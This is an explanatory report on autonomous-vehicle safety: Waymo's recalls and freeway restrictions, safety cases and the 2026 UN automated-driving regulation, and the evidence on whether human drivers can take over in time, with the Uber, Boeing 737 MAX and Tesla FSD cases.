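Judging by its report to the regulator, Waymo handled an earlier fault without restricting where its cars drove. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that some of its cars stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

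The cause was an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo had programmed the cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. That feature had caused no trouble of this kind until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the change, a car waiting behind or beside a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off. Miles driven on older releases did not reveal the problem, which is the danger Littlewood and Strigini described in software changes.

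The first known case was on 22 September 2025. Michigan Public (2025) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report about another case. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

The fix therefore began to reach the cars 44 days after the first known case, whereas the flood limit took less than a day. Waymo could have used a clock and a map to keep its cars off school bus routes at the start and end of the school day, though it would have lost some of its busiest hours. Before deciding on a recall, its Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That comparison is reasonable for judging the overall risk, but it does not explain why children should bear an avoidable risk while engineers prepare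 a fix.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix had worked, as *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported on 9 November. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

That may be less bad than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the fix had been in use for a year, or roughly ten months of school. Even with a fleet of constant size, if the fix had cut monthly violations by three-quarters, there would still have been more violations in the ten months after it than in the two months before. The later violations show that the fix did not end the problem. Judging whether it reduced the problem requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period and whether the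 later violations had the same cause.

### Broad limits and narrow ones

The restrictions that worked were broader than the hazard. A flood covers a short stretch of road, but Waymo barred its robotaxis from all faster roads wherever and whenever the flood risk was high. Work zones occupy a small part of the freeway network, but the May pause covered all of it, so the robotaxis did not have to detect work zones to comply. The filing lists no freeway work-zone entries during the pause.

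| Hazard | Limit | Time taken | How Waymo enforced it | Basis for lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded fast roads | No driving at risky times and places | Same day | Weather controls and maps | Permanent fix, still in development in May |
| Freeway work zones, May | No freeway rides | About a day after seven entries | Maps | Waymo's new software and procedures |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | No driverless freeway driving | Two days after the last three entries, in California | Maps | Evidence that satisfies the DMV |
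| School buses, 2025 | None in the filing | 44 days until the first cars had the fix | Software | No limit to lift |

When Waymo let its cars back onto freeways in June, it replaced a broad limit with a narrower one, which required the cars to stay out of closures. The company could still rely partly on outside information for planned closures. For other closures, the cars had to recognise cones and signs and respond correctly. This narrower limit failed in the autumn. Its enforcement depended on the same driving system that had failed in the spring.

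Missed detections were only part of that system's problem. In April a car detected a flood and drove on. In May some cars may have detected the cones but given priority to another hazard. The school bus fault affected cars that had already stopped. Research on whether a system recognises its limits tends to measure missed detections, but a car with a perfect detector would still have failed in at least two of these cases. A monitor that can override the driving software, as in run-time assurance, could have forced a stop once a car had detected floodwater or a stopped school bus. It would need to distinguish floods from puddles, since stopping for every puddle on a 40 mph road would create a new danger.

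Broad limits also create risks. When robotaxis are barred from freeways, their passengers still travel, often by longer routes through streets with pedestrians. If a ten-mile freeway trip became a 12-mile trip on surface streets, a million such trips would produce about eight injury crashes, at the rate of 0.67 per million miles that Waymo reports on those streets. The freeway ban would then reduce injury crashes only if the cars had more than 0.8 per million miles on freeways, and Waymo has not published a freeway rate. This calculation treats all injuries alike, whereas the DMV was concerned with road workers, who get no benefit from the ride and stand a few feet from fast traffic.

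### What would justify reopening the freeways

Waymo said that the freeway incidents the DMV cited involved no injuries or collisions, and that it had voluntarily extended the pause to other states. It described the November recalls as standard steps in improving its technology. It also pointed to its overall crash record, which covers only surface streets.

Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 closed-lane events behind the November recall, but this is only weak evidence of safety. Even if one in five entries led to a collision, and the entries were independent, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing no collisions in 11 entries. Waymo's voluntary pause deserves more credit, because the company stopped freeway trips in states whose regulators had not ordered it to.

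The June filing lists what Waymo changed but gives no test results, such as how many work zones the new software had passed or missed in simulation or on the road. A recall report need not contain such figures, and Waymo may well have had them. But the first cars returned to the freeways nine days after the update began, and outsiders could not tell from the filing whether the evidence was good enough.

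ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that California now requires Waymo to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV will review the company's corrective measures and decide whether service can resume. It has given no timetable and has not announced an acceptable miss rate or a number of work zones the cars must handle safely.

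Such a number would be hard to verify. If the fleet passed 2,000 closures a night in normal service and the DMV accepted one entry a year, the allowed rate would be one entry in 730,000 passes. By the 3/n rule, showing that rate with 95% confidence would take about 2.2 million passes without an entry. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Potter. If 20 test cars each passed five closures a night, they would need about 60 years to make that many passes.

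Better information about planned closures could greatly reduce the testing needed. If Waymo used this information to route its cars around 95% of closures, it would need about 110,000 clean passes for the same yearly target, which would take the test cars three years. Staged closures and simulation could shorten this further if they resembled real closures. But the remaining closures would be the hard ones, such as unannounced emergency repairs, and passing the same well-marked closure a thousand times would provide little evidence of how the cars would handle them.

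The freeway restriction therefore only postponed the verification work. Waymo could run a surface-street service indefinitely without evidence about how its cars handled freeway closures, but it needed that evidence to return to freeways.

### Limits of one fleet's record

Waymo reported 13 work-zone entries for April and May and 11 closed-lane events for October and November. These totals cannot show whether the June software helped, because the recall reports do not give the number of closures the cars passed. The rate per closure fell by 58% if the cars passed twice as many closures in the autumn as in the spring, but rose by 69% if they passed half as many.

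The entries also clustered, with five on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area, and three on 9 November. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so each day's entries are closer to one independent test than to several. A fleet can also repeat an error until somebody stops it, whereas a person who misreads cones usually affects only one car. That is a reason to close a road to the whole fleet after the first entry.

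Other makers may not be able to impose limits as quickly as Waymo did. Waymo owns its robotaxis and has no private drivers to persuade, so it could change the permitted roads for the whole fleet in a day. A company that sells cars to the public has less control over where they go. A competitor's shorter list of recalls also does not show that its restrictions work better. The competitor may drive fewer freeway miles, meet fewer closures, or have a weaker system for noticing that a car has entered one.

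The recalls are also a poor sample of what can go wrong within a permitted area. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and Claims Journal reports that NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating. A maker could keep its cars away from schools at certain hours, but it cannot run a city taxi service without its cars encountering children.

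## What a safety case must show, and what regulators now ask for

Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, it has to convince the state that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Test results will not be enough without an explanation of why the service is safe, given those results and the maps, procedures and software changes. A safety case is that explanation in writing. The standard definition, which *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) quotes, limits a safety case's conclusion to "a given application in a given environment", so one for dry city streets doesn't support any conclusion about snow.

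### A safety case for a driverless shuttle

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system. Its author divides that claim into smaller ones until evidence, such as a test result or a proof, can support each of them. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) calls the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim the "argument". For example, ten thousand clean test runs can't show that a vehicle stops for pedestrians unless the author can also explain why the test pedestrians resemble real ones. Engineers often diagram the structure in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

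Suppose a company wants to run a driverless electric shuttle around a business park. It travels in daylight at up to 5 metres per second, about 11 mph, on a loop closed to other motor vehicles. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) lists the hazards of such low-speed vehicles, which include collisions, hard braking, moving doors, electric shock, fire and assault on board. The company's main claim is that the shuttle carries passengers around the loop without unreasonable risk. Five smaller claims support it.

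| Claim | Carried by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle moves only on the loop, in daylight, at up to 5 m/s and with the gates shut | Restriction | Position tests, a clock, a speed limiter, locked gates |
| In those conditions, the driving software gives way to pedestrians and cyclists | Verification | Simulation, track tests, measured perception errors |
| If the software misses a stationary obstacle, a separate monitor stops the shuttle in time | Run-time monitoring | Proof of the braking rule, tests of the monitor's lidar and the brakes |
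| Braking, doors and battery do not seriously hurt passengers | Verification | Brake, door and fire tests |
| The company finds out promptly if any of these claims stops being true | In-service monitoring | Vehicle logs, gate records, incident reports |

The claims depend on one another. Standing passengers might fall if the shuttle braked at 5 metres per second squared, so the company limits braking to 2. The shuttle travels 2.5 metres during a half-second delay and another 6.25 metres while braking, so it needs 8.75 metres to stop. An engineer who worked on the monitor alone and assumed the harder braking would have set it to act at 5 metres, which is too late.

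Suppose that delivery drivers keep propping a gate open, and vans drive round the loop at 10 metres per second. The claim about operating conditions is then false. The software's testing included no vans, so its results no longer represent the shuttle's operating conditions. The monitor's proof covers only stationary obstacles. The shuttle takes three seconds to stop, in which time an oncoming van covers 30 metres, so the monitor would have to detect the van from 38.75 metres away. Even then, the van could hit the stopped shuttle. The main claim no longer holds, even though every component works as designed.

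The company could test the shuttle with vans, but the gates were meant to make that testing unnecessary. Or it could fit sensors that keep the shuttle at its stop until every gate is shut. A delivery driver who left a gate open would then mostly cause delays.

### Matching confidence to risk

Some claims need stronger evidence than others. Burton argued in 2026 that the confidence engineers need in a component should match its contribution to risk. This principle helps determine when a regulator may approve a restricted system on weaker evidence.

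Suppose the shuttle would have one serious accident per 1,000 hours when sharing the loop with vans, and the company is allowed only one such accident per million hours of service. The gates may then be open for no more than one operating hour in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 independent spot checks that all found the gates shut would support that figure with 95% confidence. Without gates, showing that the software handles vans well enough would take three million hours without such an accident. A regulator can therefore accept a safety case with almost no evidence about vans if the evidence about the gates is strong.

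The same exchange does not work when a restriction leaves a component's contribution unchanged. A robotaxi confined to one neighbourhood, for example, relies on its perception software as much in each mile as it did before.

Small trials are harder to judge. If ten shuttles each run for 1,000 hours, and they might have one serious accident per 100,000 hours, the chance of an accident during the trial is about 10%. A regulator may accept that risk because of what the trial will teach. But a pedestrian beside one of those shuttles bears the same risk per hour as in a full service. The regulator would be accepting a higher risk than usual for a limited time, and the company should say so in the safety case instead of claiming that the small fleet makes each shuttle safer.

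The principle also applies to people and procedures. Fraunhofer IKS's *Closing the gaps* argues that technical measures alone cannot reduce the remaining risk of such complex systems to a tolerable level, and that operating procedures, safety management and regulatory limits also contribute. If the shuttle's safety depends on a guard locking the gates each morning, the company needs evidence that the guard does so reliably.

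### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, with the safety case as their central requirement. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the forum voted twice. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote, all in favour. Under that agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. In the other vote, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the same rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

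The version under the 1958 agreement is Regulation No. 185. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation takes effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. That would take 13 objections, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote.

The rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain (ODD). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that these include level 3 systems, which may require the driver to resume control. In March, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs'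 *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

The table lists the main requirements of the January 2026 draft, as the law firm Sidley describes them in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. The last column draws mainly on comments that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a car industry group, sent to the US regulator NHTSA.

| Requirement | What the maker must do | What the draft left open |
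|---|---|---|
| ODD description | State the geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users | How to approve later changes to the ODD |
| Safety management system | Manage safety from development to service, with internal and external audits | How often audits take place, and who is qualified to do them |
| Credible testing | Combine simulation, track and road tests, and show that the simulation is credible | How many scenarios are enough |
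| Safety case | Give claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk, and have them independently reviewed | Whether the reviewer may work for the maker |
| In-service monitoring and reporting | Investigate safety-relevant events, report them and learn from them | Whether a trivial injury counts as needing "medical attention" |
| Data recording | Store safety-related data in a standard format and protect it from tampering | Technical details that the drafters settled later |

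Most of the final changes between April and June were editorial, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), but the drafters also amended the fallback and data recording requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) proposed storing camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. A recording of that length would have covered the Uber crash of 2018 from the first radar detection to the impact.

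The ODD requirement matters most to a maker that relies on restricting where its system operates. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that makers already have a strong incentive to define their ODDs precisely, because a loose definition increases the work of validation. That is true, but makers also face commercial pressure to widen their ODDs. The Alliance also asks that incremental changes to an ODD not require full recertification. This is reasonable when a maker adds one more street of a familiar kind, but the regulator would need a rule for when small changes add up to a large one.

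### What "no unreasonable risk" leaves to judgement

The rules set no maximum crash rate or minimum test mileage. The January draft required a system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", but did not define that driver.

The Alliance objects that nobody can currently measure this standard, and quotes NHTSA's statement that the necessary data, methods and metrics do not yet exist. It would prefer to rely for now on the absence of unreasonable risk, but that is no easier to measure. Its stronger objection is to another requirement in the draft, that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". Under a literal reading, a car that caused a single crash in a billion miles would break that rule, even though the remaining risk might be reasonable.

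GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposed explanation of the standard, under which each maker would explain how it determines and applies the concept of a competent and careful driver. Makers could compare the system with a driver model, examine its behaviour, or combine several approaches, with none presumed better.

This freedom can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second. A model driver who reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in 15 metres. One who takes a second to react needs 20 metres and hits the pedestrian. If an automated car also hits the pedestrian, it fails the comparison with the first driver but not with the second. Both reaction times are plausible for a careful person, so the assessor has to examine why the maker chose one of them.

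Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, stress that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need a common understanding of safety and risk to set expectations of one another. The UN's interpretation guidance may provide part of that understanding, although GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes it as adding no new obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the working party that drafted the rules sent a revised version of the guidance to the forum for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027. Regulation No. 185 should have been in force for over a month by then, so the first assessors may have to work from a draft.

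Governments are already discussing amendments. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists working papers from October 2026, including a British one that identifies requirements in the regulation with no matching assessment instructions, and instructions that match no requirement. A Japanese one warns that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident in an "end-to-end" system, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. A later GlobalAutoRegs summary reports a common view that the existing rules generally suit these systems. They do, in that a safety case can contain any claim, but an end-to-end model may have no separate perception stage for engineers to test, so its maker has fewer places to divide a large claim into smaller ones.

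Countries also differ in how they will use the rules. Regulators in the European Union approve a vehicle before it goes on sale, whereas American makers certify their own. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country in the 1998 agreement considers how to bring the rules into its own law, and may decline if it gives written notice. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and work zones, and is taking comments until July 2027.

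China's mandatory standard, published on 30 July 2026, is more detailed and applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, a level 3 system whose driver fails to take over must be able to change lanes to reach a minimal risk condition. An assessor can test that directly, whereas "no unreasonable risk" leaves room to argue over whether stopping in a live lane is acceptable.

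### The dispute over structured arguments

Engineers who must argue that a system is safe have a motive to look for evidence that it is. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) treats this as a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports another criticism, that safety cases give false assurance because it is very difficult to write an adequate one or to review one effectively.

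A neat diagram can make a weak safety case harder to spot. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) says that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which sets out a safety argument as a diagram, helps people find gaps in the argument but gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. For example, *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) builds a safety case for SimLingo, an experimental AI driver that also follows instructions in ordinary language. One goal in that case is that SimLingo processes information from its camera properly. The goal fits well into the diagram, but the word "properly" hides the old problem that nobody can specify what every pedestrian looks like.

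The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, and Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that competent work on it would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. An independent adviser had taken part in the work, but the manufacturer left 40% of the hazards open, and many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

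There is little evidence on how often safety cases succeed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* cites a research survey that found little empirical support for them, and a study in which most practitioners considered them effective. Practitioners know the method best but may also be the most inclined to believe in it. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* links the rise of structured arguments to two disasters of 1988, the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Clapham rail crash, where safety documentation was poor and unsystematic. Those disasters are a reason to want better arguments, but they are not evidence that structured arguments prevent accidents.

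Defenders of safety cases offer several remedies for bias. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* proposes basing the argument on a hazard analysis that engineers have already completed. Hazard analysts are trying to show that dangers exist, so they have less reason to overlook them. For the shuttle, before anyone wrote that the gates stay shut, analysts would ask how a gate could end up open.

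Another remedy is to write the doubts into the safety case. In a method called Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby ask authors to record "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and to answer each one. A reviewer can then see which doubts the author considered and look for others. Some researchers also put numbers on confidence, as *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* does. If an argument needs five independent claims to be true, and the author is 95% sure of each, the author should be only 77% sure of all five.

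The UN draft requires independent review. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replies that the outcome is "inherently dependent on the personnel and judgment involved", that an outside reviewer does not remove this subjectivity, and that no country yet has the technical capacity for assessments as deep as the draft envisages. The Alliance represents the companies that would be reviewed, but the Nimrod case supports its main point. A reviewer is useful only with enough skill, time and independence to reject a safety argument, and the draft did not specify the qualifications a reviewer needs.

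### Safety indicators in service

The strongest check on a safety case is how the vehicles perform after approval. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, describes how data from vehicles in service can help regulators assess whether the maker's safety claims are valid. Engineers call these measurements safety performance indicators. "Lagging" indicators count harm, such as crashes and injuries, and "leading" indicators count its precursors, such as near misses.

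An indicator is most useful when it tests a particular claim. The shuttle's safety case allows the gates to be open for one operating hour in 1,000. If the records show them open for five hours out of the first 1,000, the claim is almost certainly false, and the company can stop the service that day. With the gates open that often, the shuttle would have one serious accident with a van per 200,000 hours, so a regulator who waited for accidents would probably learn nothing for years.

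General indicators of risky driving are harder to interpret. A European Commission paper among the October working papers tested several on American recordings of human drivers, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, scored 0.832. These are good results for human drivers, but an automated car can react faster and may safely follow more closely. It may also keep a safe distance from every vehicle it detects and still hit one it fails to detect. The maker would therefore have to show that an indicator predicts crashes for its own system before using it to support a claim.

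Someone also has to decide in advance what the company will do when an indicator crosses its limit. If a safety case had required Waymo to suspend freeway driving after one entry into a work zone, the five entries that followed eight days later, in Phoenix on 19 April 2026, might not have happened.

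## Whether people can take over in time

A safety case can include a claim about a person, for example that the driver will brake if the software misses a stopped lorry. That claim needs evidence like any other. Engineers can test a brake ten thousand times in a laboratory, but a driver may face an emergency after months without a software mistake, and may be tired or distracted when it happens.

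Under J3016, the driver's job depends on the level of automation. At level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must always watch the road. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals them to.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why relying on an operator to take over tends to fail. Engineers automate a job partly because they think people are slow and unreliable, yet they leave the operator the cases they could not work out how to automate.

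The operator is also badly prepared to take over. Bainbridge's examples come mostly from chemical and power plants, where an experienced operator can bring the output smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth. These skills fade without practice, so an expert who has only monitored the plant for years may perform like a beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

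Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to take over suddenly cannot prepare this way.

People also cannot watch reliably for rare faults. Laboratory studies have shown that when little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on it for more than about half an hour. An alarm can signal faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person monitoring it has no good way to check those decisions as they happen.

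A better system can therefore be less safe with the same person supervising it. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver misses 0.5% of them, so it crashes once every two million miles. A new release makes a mistake only every 100,000 miles, or once in nine years for someone who drives 30 miles a day. If the driver relaxes and misses 10% of them, the car crashes once every million miles, twice as often as before.

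Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on practice, simulator training and systems that fail obviously. She noted that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. Car makers can't easily require owners to train in simulators.

### How long drivers take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. In each, the car drove itself until an alarm or a hazard required the person to brake, steer or press a button. Take-over time was the time from the alarm or hazard to the person's first action. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and only five used real cars.

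The experiments produced 520 average times for different conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Comparisons within experiments showed what made people slower or faster:

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower |
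| Looking at a fixed screen | 0.29 s slower |
| Sound added to a visual alarm, or vibration used instead | 1.41 s faster |
| Second takeover in the experiment | 1.00 s faster |

The results for closed eyes and for the type of alarm come from five or fewer studies each. The result for second takeovers is the most worrying for real driving, because an owner whose car has driven well for a year will be facing a first takeover. Participants in the experiments were one second slower in their first takeover than in their second, even though they probably suspected that something would happen.

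People also take longer to take over when they have more warning. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of 25 earlier studies that gives average takeover times for four common warning periods. The last two columns of the table below apply those times to a car travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) towards a stationary obstacle and braking at 5 metres per second squared.

| Warning | Average takeover time | Distance left | Result |
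|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 56 m | Hits the obstacle at 18.5 m/s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 59 m | Hits the obstacle at 17.7 m/s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 99 m | Stops |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 119 m | Stops |

An average driver stops in time with six seconds' warning, but a driver who is 1.5 seconds slower would still hit the obstacle at nearly 13 metres per second, even with seven seconds' warning. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) stress that their meta-analysis is limited because it combined averages, while the drivers who crash are the unusually slow ones.

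### Reacting before understanding

A driver can grab the wheel without knowing what is in the next lane. Martens and Zhang point out that the meta-analysis measured only how quickly drivers took over, not how well, although Liang (2025) credits it with showing that longer warnings make takeovers better as well as slower. The evidence on quality comes from a smaller review of eleven studies, which also concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over.

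A 2017 study by Zhenji Lu and colleagues measured awareness directly by showing people short videos of traffic and asking them to reconstruct the scene. After about seven seconds people could place the surrounding cars fairly well, but they needed 20 seconds or more to judge the cars' relative speeds. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers took 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steer steadily again. A driver may therefore react within three seconds of an alarm but swerve into an overtaking car.

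UN Regulation No. 157, which covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over. If the driver has not responded by then, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop. Zhang and colleagues cite another review that judged ten seconds adequate. That is long enough for most people to react and see where other cars are, but too short for them to judge speeds well.

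Even so, some drivers will be late. Suppose takeover times among people holding a phone average 3.6 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long tail typical of reaction times. About 3% of drivers would then need more than seven seconds, and 0.3% more than ten. In a fleet that makes 10,000 takeover requests a day, about 30 drivers a day would miss the ten-second limit.

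To give ten seconds' warning, the car also has to predict the problem. At 130 kilometres per hour it covers 361 metres in that time, so it can warn the driver that a mapped motorway is about to end, but not that a tyre will fall off a lorry 80 metres ahead. The regulation therefore requires the car to keep driving during the warning and to brake for an imminent collision by itself. The maker of a level 3 car has to verify its behaviour for those ten seconds in every condition that may trigger a takeover request, including some outside its operational design domain (ODD). Bainbridge similarly concluded that if a failure in an industrial plant develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide a reliable automatic response and the harm would be unacceptable.

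A level 2 system does not have to give ten seconds' notice, because the driver must already be watching the road. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers these systems, instead requires the car to prompt drivers to look back at the road once they have looked away for about five seconds, in which time a car at motorway speed travels 180 metres.

### The test car in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 depended on this kind of supervision. Uber had programmed its software to wait one second after predicting an imminent collision, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and expected the safety driver to deal with real emergencies. The software predicted the collision 1.2 seconds before impact and sounded the alarm with 0.2 seconds left. That was too late for the driver to take over, since the fastest average takeover time in the meta-analysis is 0.69 seconds.

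Avoiding the crash therefore depended on the safety driver noticing Herzberg without an alert. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause.

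The NTSB also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It could have expected lapses from one person watching a mostly competent machine for hours at night. To support its safety argument, Uber needed evidence of how often its drivers looked away, which the cameras in its cars could have supplied.

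Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. These are the manufacturer's own simulations, but they suggest that conventional automatic braking would have protected Herzberg much better than the safety driver did.

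### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The system involved, MCAS, was conventional software with no machine learning, and it did what its specification required. Boeing's safety analysis relied on the crews taking over, which they did not manage to do.

MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. It used one sensor at a time, and in both accidents that sensor was faulty. Each push lasted up to about ten seconds. The pilots could counter it with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds later.

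Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise the fault and respond within about four seconds, as they would to an older fault with similar effects. According to a 2020 congressional report, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic. The NTSB found that Boeing's tests had reproduced the nose-down movement but not the other effects of a faulty sensor, such as a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. Real crews had to work out that several alarms had a single cause.

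The Lion Air crew in the first accident also did not know MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped automatic nose-down movements, but Boeing had disabled this for MCAS. The Ethiopian Airlines crew in the second accident knew about MCAS and cut the power to its motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air.

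Testers can check the response time claimed in a safety case by using ordinary crews, with all the alarms sounding and no advance notice. The revised MCAS relies less on pilots because it compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can counter with the column.

### Tesla's supervised driving

Tesla's FSD, a level 2 driver-assistance system that operates on almost any road, is the largest test of using a driver in place of verification. Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting its application for approval in Europe, argues that the system's safety depends on the whole arrangement and is "not contingent on flawless performance". That arrangement includes a camera that monitors the driver, escalating warnings and the driver's ability to take over.

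The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026 after more than 1.6 million kilometres of road tests, according to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*. Nordic regulators then raised doubts about speeding, winter safety and its name. Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Dutch, according to Faisal's *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (2026). Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. EU countries may vote on 15 December on whether to approve it across the bloc (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026). France will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

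Tesla asked for exemptions from Regulation No. 171. One lets the car stop asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel as long as the camera can see them. Another lets it begin manoeuvres such as lane changes even when it has detected that the driver is inattentive. Tesla's evidence for the second is that the car had warned the driver about inattention in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million North American lane changes. That is still nearly 13 million, and it excludes any inattention the monitoring missed.

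*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman has asked NHTSA, the road safety regulator, whether that monitoring works. The videos show that it can fail, but not how often. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objects to allowing hands-off driving in cities based on a single national approval.

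Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in its manually driven cars with active safety features, depending on the type of road. It acknowledges that it could not adjust for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers choose when to use FSD and may drive the hardest stretches themselves. After a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) called Tesla's safety analysis weak and misleading in a letter. In Europe, Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles without a collision caused by the system. By the 3/n rule, that rules out a rate above one such collision per 264,000 miles when a trained employee is ready to intervene.

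Even a fair comparison would measure the driver and the software together. It could justify selling the system to drivers who supervise it as well as the drivers in the data did, but it could not justify removing the driver or relaxing the monitoring.

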